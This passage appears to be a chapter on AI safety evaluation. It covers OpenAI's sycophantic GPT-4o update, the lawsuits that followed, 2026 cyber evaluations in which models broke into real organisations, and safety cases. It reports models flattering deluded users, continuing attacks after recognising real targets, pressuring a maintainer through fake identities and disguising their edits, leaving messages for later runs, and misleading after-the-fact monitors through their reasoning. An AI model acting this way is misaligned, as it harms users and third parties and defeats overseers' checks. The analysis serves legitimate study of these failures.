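Chatbot developers also learn from data that their own products generate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were deluded or about to do something reckless. This behaviour is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to please the people judging them without improving the answers. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

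### How the update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores each answer with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

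The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
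|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared sets of maths, coding, chat and personality questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

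OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the required tests measured it. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed the good scores against a few people's misgivings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance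 because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it. The IronFleet case was different because its developers had proved their program correct against a specification that lacked a requirement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

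### What the tests assumed about the user

In its safety evaluations, OpenAI treated the user mainly as a possible attacker seeking dangerous help from the model. In the trial, it treated the user as a judge of the product. Both times, it considered the user part of the environment and took their state of mind as given. A user who gradually loses touch with reality while talking to a friendly chatbot is not an attacker and may well rate it highly.

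OpenAI has not said how long its test conversations were. But in the training it describes, answers are rated one at a time, and nothing in its account of the trial suggests that anyone followed the same people for weeks to see how they were doing. OpenAI wrote in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

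A small trial would also miss rare harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 and the trial has 50,000 users. The expected number of harmed users in the trial is 0.5, and the chance of none is about 61%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean 5,000 people harmed after release. Even if one of those people had been in the trial, it would have recorded only whether they were satisfied.

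The update was in use for less than a week, so we can't learn from it how a sycophantic model affects someone over months. The evidence on longer periods comes from other versions of ChatGPT. In August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

### Why approval can rise while a person gets worse

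A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when they read it. This is a fair guide to quality for a question about spreadsheets, because the user will soon notice if a formula is wrong, but a poor one when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one or prefers the bad one.

OpenAI has given the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and tells ChatGPT that he can drive around the clock. One possible answer tells him to rest and not to drive. Another admires his energy. Suppose that training combines the main signal with the user's rating, giving the rating a weight of w:

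$$\text{score} = (1 - w) \times \text{main signal} + w \times \text{user rating}$$

| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Score if w = 0.25 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to rest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| Admires his energy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

With these invented numbers, the better answer wins as long as w is below 0.4. The example also shows how changes that each look harmless can do damage together. If two changes each moved a quarter of the weight towards whatever pleases users, the model would still give the better answer when either was tested alone, but would switch to the worse one with both in place.

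Over several weeks, ChatGPT's answers can also change the person who rates them. Suppose a man thinks he may have discovered a new law of physics. At first he has doubts, and he gives a thumbs-up to 60% of encouraging answers and 40% of sceptical ones. After a month of encouragement, he is convinced. He has stopped sleeping properly and no longer talks to the friends who questioned the idea, and he now approves of 90% of encouraging answers and 10% of sceptical ones. Encouraging answers get higher ratings because his condition has worsened. If OpenAI trains on those ratings, ChatGPT becomes more likely to encourage the next person, a feedback loop that the theory of performative prediction describes.

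An experiment supports the first part of this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

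The study by Cheng and colleagues comes close to showing directly that user approval and user welfare can move in opposite directions. But it measured people's stated intentions shortly after they read the answers, and being stubborn about a quarrel is far less serious than psychosis.

OpenAI's initial remedy was to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would catch advice that people come to regret, but it might not help the amateur physicist, who could be satisfied for as long as he believes in his discovery.

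### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) stated that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

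Long conversations would be riskier even without this degradation, because they contain more answers. If one answer in 1,000 breaks the safeguards, independently of the others, someone who receives ten answers has a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while someone who receives 1,000 has a 63% chance. A test that scores single answers would show 99.9% reliability for both people. If the safeguards also weaken as the conversation goes on, the second person's risk is higher still. The people who talk to a chatbot for longest may also have few other people to talk to.

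OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious trouble. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently put weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the estimated shares correspond to the following numbers of people.

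| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the numbers together would count them more than once. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. The estimate doesn't support that, because someone can show signs of mania while asking about a business plan.

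These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anybody's condition. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, so a product with 800 million users will have many such users. The figures are consistent with ChatGPT having made all of these people ill, made none of them ill, or helped most of them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, or who used a less agreeable version. The figures do show how many vulnerable people a change in the model's manner could reach. If a sycophantic update made things worse for only 1% of the 560,000, it would harm 5,600 people.

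The shares are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because such rare cases are hard to detect. Suppose 500 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them, or 400. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300. The detector would then flag 0.07% of users when the true share is 0.05%, and more than 40% of its flags would be mistakes. The measured share could just as well be too low, since some people won't say anything that a detector would recognise.

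### Testing the person as well as the model

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues had proposed a broader approach to testing two years earlier, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They argued that context determines whether something a model can do will cause harm, so evaluators should work at three levels: capability (what the model itself produces), human interaction (what happens to the people who use it), and systemic impact (the effect on society once the model is in wide use).

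For false information, an evaluator at the first level would count a model's factual errors. At the second, she would find out whether readers believe them, and at the third, whether people's general trust in information declines. For sycophancy, the three questions might be whether the model praises bad ideas, whether people who use it make worse decisions, and whether a society in which hundreds of millions of people consult the same flattering model becomes worse at settling disagreements. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing safety evaluations and found that most were at the first level. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 fit that pattern. The user trial involved people, but it collected their opinions of the model and didn't measure its effects on them.

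Second-level tests take longer because researchers have to wait to see how the participants are affected. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported one a month before the sycophancy update. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

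The assigned conditions made only modest differences. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, whichever condition they were in. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed participants. A four-week trial of 981 volunteers is far too small to detect a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

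It would be unethical to expose people to a model that might make them psychotic, so researchers have tested long conversations with simulated users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios in which a user develops a delusion over 12 messages, for example that he has a divine mission. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns where one was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered none. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion and the harm he was considering.

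Tests with these scripted users can show that a model goes along with a growing delusion, but not whether the conversation would make a real person ill. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, they are still first-level tests, though with more realistic input, and so are most of OpenAI's newer tests.

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it revise the model. On over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, it said, the new version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Part of this gap arose because OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, as it explained in an accompanying technical document, so the old version was bound to score badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller but still substantial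 improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses in such conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the right response is often debatable. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected for difficulty.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company was simulating extended conversations about mental health as part of its evaluations. In May, OpenAI expanded the system boundary again to include earlier conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. If a person mentions on Monday that they want to hurt someone, then asks an innocent-sounding question in a new conversation on Thursday, ChatGPT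 can use the summary to connect the two. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says the model uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

According to OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements on its default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI didn't publish the starting levels, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries' factual accuracy was good but not perfect, at 4.34 out of 5, and a false note that someone is suicidal could make ChatGPT treat that person's ordinary questions with suspicion.

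These changes address the problem much more directly than the April 2025 tests did. OpenAI now includes sycophancy evaluations in its release process and has committed to letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trial looks good. It has also added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard set. But these tests still measure ChatGPT's responses, and there is still little public evidence on whether users are better off.

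### The lawsuits

Several families and state governments have alleged in court that ChatGPT caused harm. The following paragraphs describe their allegations, OpenAI's responses, and any court rulings.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods and offered to help draft a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its response, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

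Both sides' accounts could be accurate but incomplete. A chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still give a dangerous answer later. OpenAI had described this kind of breakdown in general terms on the day the Raines sued. But a dangerous answer would not by itself prove that the person would have lived without it.

More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of them into one proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI asked the public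 to reserve judgement, because the first filings in such cases often leave out many of the circumstances.

In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a separate case to proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with encouragement from ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling was about overlap with state court cases, so it doesn't show that the allegation is true. A Mondaq review of the law in this area noted that the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

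On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits are separate but coordinated and share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

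OpenAI says the sycophancy in its April 2025 update was a mistake, and it reversed the update within days, at some embarrassment to itself. A mistake explains the update better than a deliberate scheme does, but it doesn't fully answer the states' complaints. A company can train a model to be agreeable without intending the extreme version, and the states are also complaining about years of other conduct.

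The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other "industry-leading age-specific protections", and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens that August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that launch. The states answered that it was far from clear the current version was less dangerous. A week earlier, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had said that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

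OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average doesn't show whether some teenagers use it heavily. If 99 teenagers spend 12 minutes a day on it and one spends five hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on the same day that the states filed. In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's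 argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the courts accept that argument, OpenAI will still not be legally responsible for the people its users go on to hurt, even though its newer tests already include harm to others.

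## Cyber evaluations that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI models taking tests of hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took about seven months to discover one of its cases. The tests were capability evaluations, which developers run before release, partly to find out how strong a model's safeguards need to be. They measure what a model can do, whether or not it would normally do it, while the tests OpenAI added after the sycophancy episode measure how a chatbot tends to behave.

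### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which security experts also use for training. The testers build a network for a made-up company, hide secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tell the model to break in and find it, without telling it how. The model uses a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, and it may work for more than a day.

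Anthropic's public Claude models come with classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with cyberattacks. Testers switch the classifiers off for capture-the-flag exercises, which would otherwise measure very little. When Anthropic later ran the classifiers on the records of three exercises, they triggered on the instructions alone, before the model had done anything. In the cases below, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, which is part of the model itself.

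A company that releases a model can argue that the model isn't capable of much harm, that safeguards would block the harm, or that the model can't reach anything important. A tester can't use the first argument, because the test is meant to find out what the model can do, and has given up most of the second, so the tester has to rely on containment. Anthropic wrote that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This argument has the form "if A, then G", where A is "the model can't reach any real system" and G is "nobody outside the test gets hurt". To establish A, the tester has to solve Lampson's confinement problem.

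### What Anthropic found in its records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for similar incidents. It had found three by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them.

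Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation firm, had built the capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but didn't limit where it could look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, which neither company knew, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between them.

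In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The table draws on the July post and on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Got into a third party's system and read one person's personal information | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
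| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Obtained several hundred rows of a company's production data, and in at least one run altered records | Recognised in every run that the company was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
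| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and got into one company's systems | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

The harmful package was publicly available for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them, so the package did much less damage than it could have. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

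Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Someone who closely watched 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. But four of the six were runs of a single exercise, whose made-up company happened to share a name with a real one, so reading a few records from every exercise would have been a better check than reading a random sample of all the runs.

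The models had also reached dead ends. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold kept the task going.

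The safety of these exercises therefore depended on a second assumption about the environment, that a model could either solve the task or quit. Anthropic tested this by replaying the internal model's run from the point where the target disappeared, this time telling the model how to end a failed task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

The first review missed the January incident because Anthropic had searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and some other runs also had access. The review thus depended on Anthropic knowing which tests had a connection, which it had got wrong before. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, which turned up no further cases of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts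 to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and few other developers could afford a search on this scale.

Other developers had used the same supplier, Irregular. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". This OpenAI incident is separate from the one at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, identifies Google as the fourth company affected. The failure was shared because all four competitors had relied on one firm's configuration. Irregular told them about the problem in late July, but they disclosed it separately, with Google last. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients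 were affected.

### Deliberate internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

The evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

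In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

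Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs and misbehaved in nine of them (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could affect one another through the public internet, which was an unmodelled channel between runs.

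On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

Anthropic's safety argument assumed a barrier that didn't exist. AISI knew there was no barrier, so its argument relied on agents using their internet access only as AISI intended. It had judged the risk of other uses acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Assumptions about what models won't do need rechecking with every new model, and evaluators are often among the first to run one.

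### Beliefs about being in a simulation

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents more on mistakes in how the tests were set up and run than on an alignment failure, in which the model behaves in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic reasoned that Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones because it had been told it had no internet access. Claude's assumption was reasonable at first, because designers of these exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

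Anthropic's July post made fairly clear that this explanation never fitted Opus 4.7. In all four runs, the model recognised that it was attacking a real company, but this never made it stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A false belief that it was in a simulation can't explain that, though a false belief that it had permission might.

For the September assessment, Anthropic tested both beliefs by replaying the run with small changes to what the model saw.

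| What Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to continue | 0% |

Opus 4.7 evidently responded to signs of whether it had permission but hardly ever looked for them, questioning its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether it had permission, the model usually said yes, but when Anthropic asked who had granted that permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

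Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because it repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as real. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt that a website was real.

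Another experiment is stronger evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. If a false belief had been causing this behaviour, weakening the belief should have made the behaviour less frequent.

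The model did respond to stronger signals. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

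Even a sincere belief that it was in a simulation would only partly excuse the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model encounters 999 simulated environments for every real one, and then sees evidence that is 50 times more likely in a real environment. The odds that this environment is real are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The model would be right that it is probably in a simulation, but a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's computers is still far too high.

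In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 also estimated a 5% probability that its target was real when asked. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and did not stop. Anthropic also suggests that training models mostly in simulated environments may bias them towards concluding that they are in a simulation.

The internal research model was the encouraging case in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within the next 200. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

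### Operational failure, misalignment or both

Anthropic's four incidents happened because the environment was not sealed and the model continued when it had reason to think it was attacking a real organisation. Fixing either fault would have prevented all four. Calling them operational failures describes only the first fault. In September, Anthropic dropped its earlier interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements, and it identified two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

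The AISI incident supports the revised reading because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, yet Mythos 5 still acted against real people. AISI's set-up also contributed, since a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is still unsure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

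Anthropic now thinks that its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed to the model's misaligned behaviour, though it has not identified a single root cause. The first version was trained on some impossible tasks, for which it earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the second version, trained without them, much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic chose the second, which it now considers a mistake.

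Anthropic also built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the model could find the flag only by going outside the stated limits. In the other, it couldn't finish a programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
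| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These results don't show a simple trend of more advanced models responding more appropriately, a possibility Anthropic had cautiously raised in July. Mythos 5 did far worse than the older Opus 4.7, and even Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the flag exercise. The absolute rates are probably too high, because another AI was running the tests and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

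It is also unclear what the results imply for real systems. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they correctly concluded in their reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can't safely test what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but found nothing this severe in its tests before release. Those tests did not include a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar gap, because they moved the stabiliser without the misleading alarms that would accompany a real sensor failure.

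### Realism against containment

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. The company had hardened the systems it counted as its own, but its most capable models were also running, with fewer safeguards, on machines that others had set up.

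Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks an action if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, cyber evaluations must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each one. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor every run as it happens. With these measures in place, Anthropic has resumed its own cyber evaluations and those run by outside organisations.

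One of the new rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has configured the network wrongly, the claim that the model has no access is false and gives it a reason to treat real websites as fake, whereas the instruction not to use the internet still applies. The change is easy to make, and Anthropic's experiments with reminders suggest that it would help, though the effect may weaken over a long run.

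AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its evaluation work.

Containment makes the tests less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a model that does badly in a sealed network might do much better with public tools and information. The developer would then underestimate the model and release it with safeguards that are too weak. Testers can copy useful tools into the sealed network, but only the tools they think of, and a capable model might have found better ones.

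AISI is seeking a compromise by building detailed controls over which connections its simulated networks allow. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access for particular evaluations if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. There should usually be time to intervene, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

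However, a monitor can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reads records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that checks network traffic would avoid this problem, because a connection to the public internet looks the same whatever the model has written about it.

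Outside investigators have so far published less about these incidents than the organisations that ran the tests have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

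By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff. AISI also planned a review by METR. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. That month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they did not have that access and did not investigate the incidents. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's.

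## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some developers and governments want to use safety cases to decide whether such a model is safe enough to use. Whoever writes the case has to define "the system", which could be the model alone or everything up to and including the company that runs it. A test of the model may reveal little about the company.

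### Four meanings of "the system"

The narrowest meaning is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. The table lists three wider meanings.

| The system | What it adds | What a narrower test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its scaffold | Instructions, tools and memory | The model stores what it learns in one session and uses it in the next. |
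| A particular deployment | Users, permissions, monitors and reviewers | An engineer gives the model a password that it couldn't have obtained by itself. |
| The organisation | The managers, budgets and procedures behind the deployment | Managers cut the time for reviews to meet a deadline. |

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can sabotage a company's software. The numbers here are invented. The model first has to work out how the company monitors changes, which it manages in 1% of attempts. Once it knows, it gets a harmful change past the monitor 20% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.2% of all attempts. The company then connects the model to its internal documents, one of which describes the monitor. The success rate rises a hundredfold, to 20%, although the model's weights have not changed.

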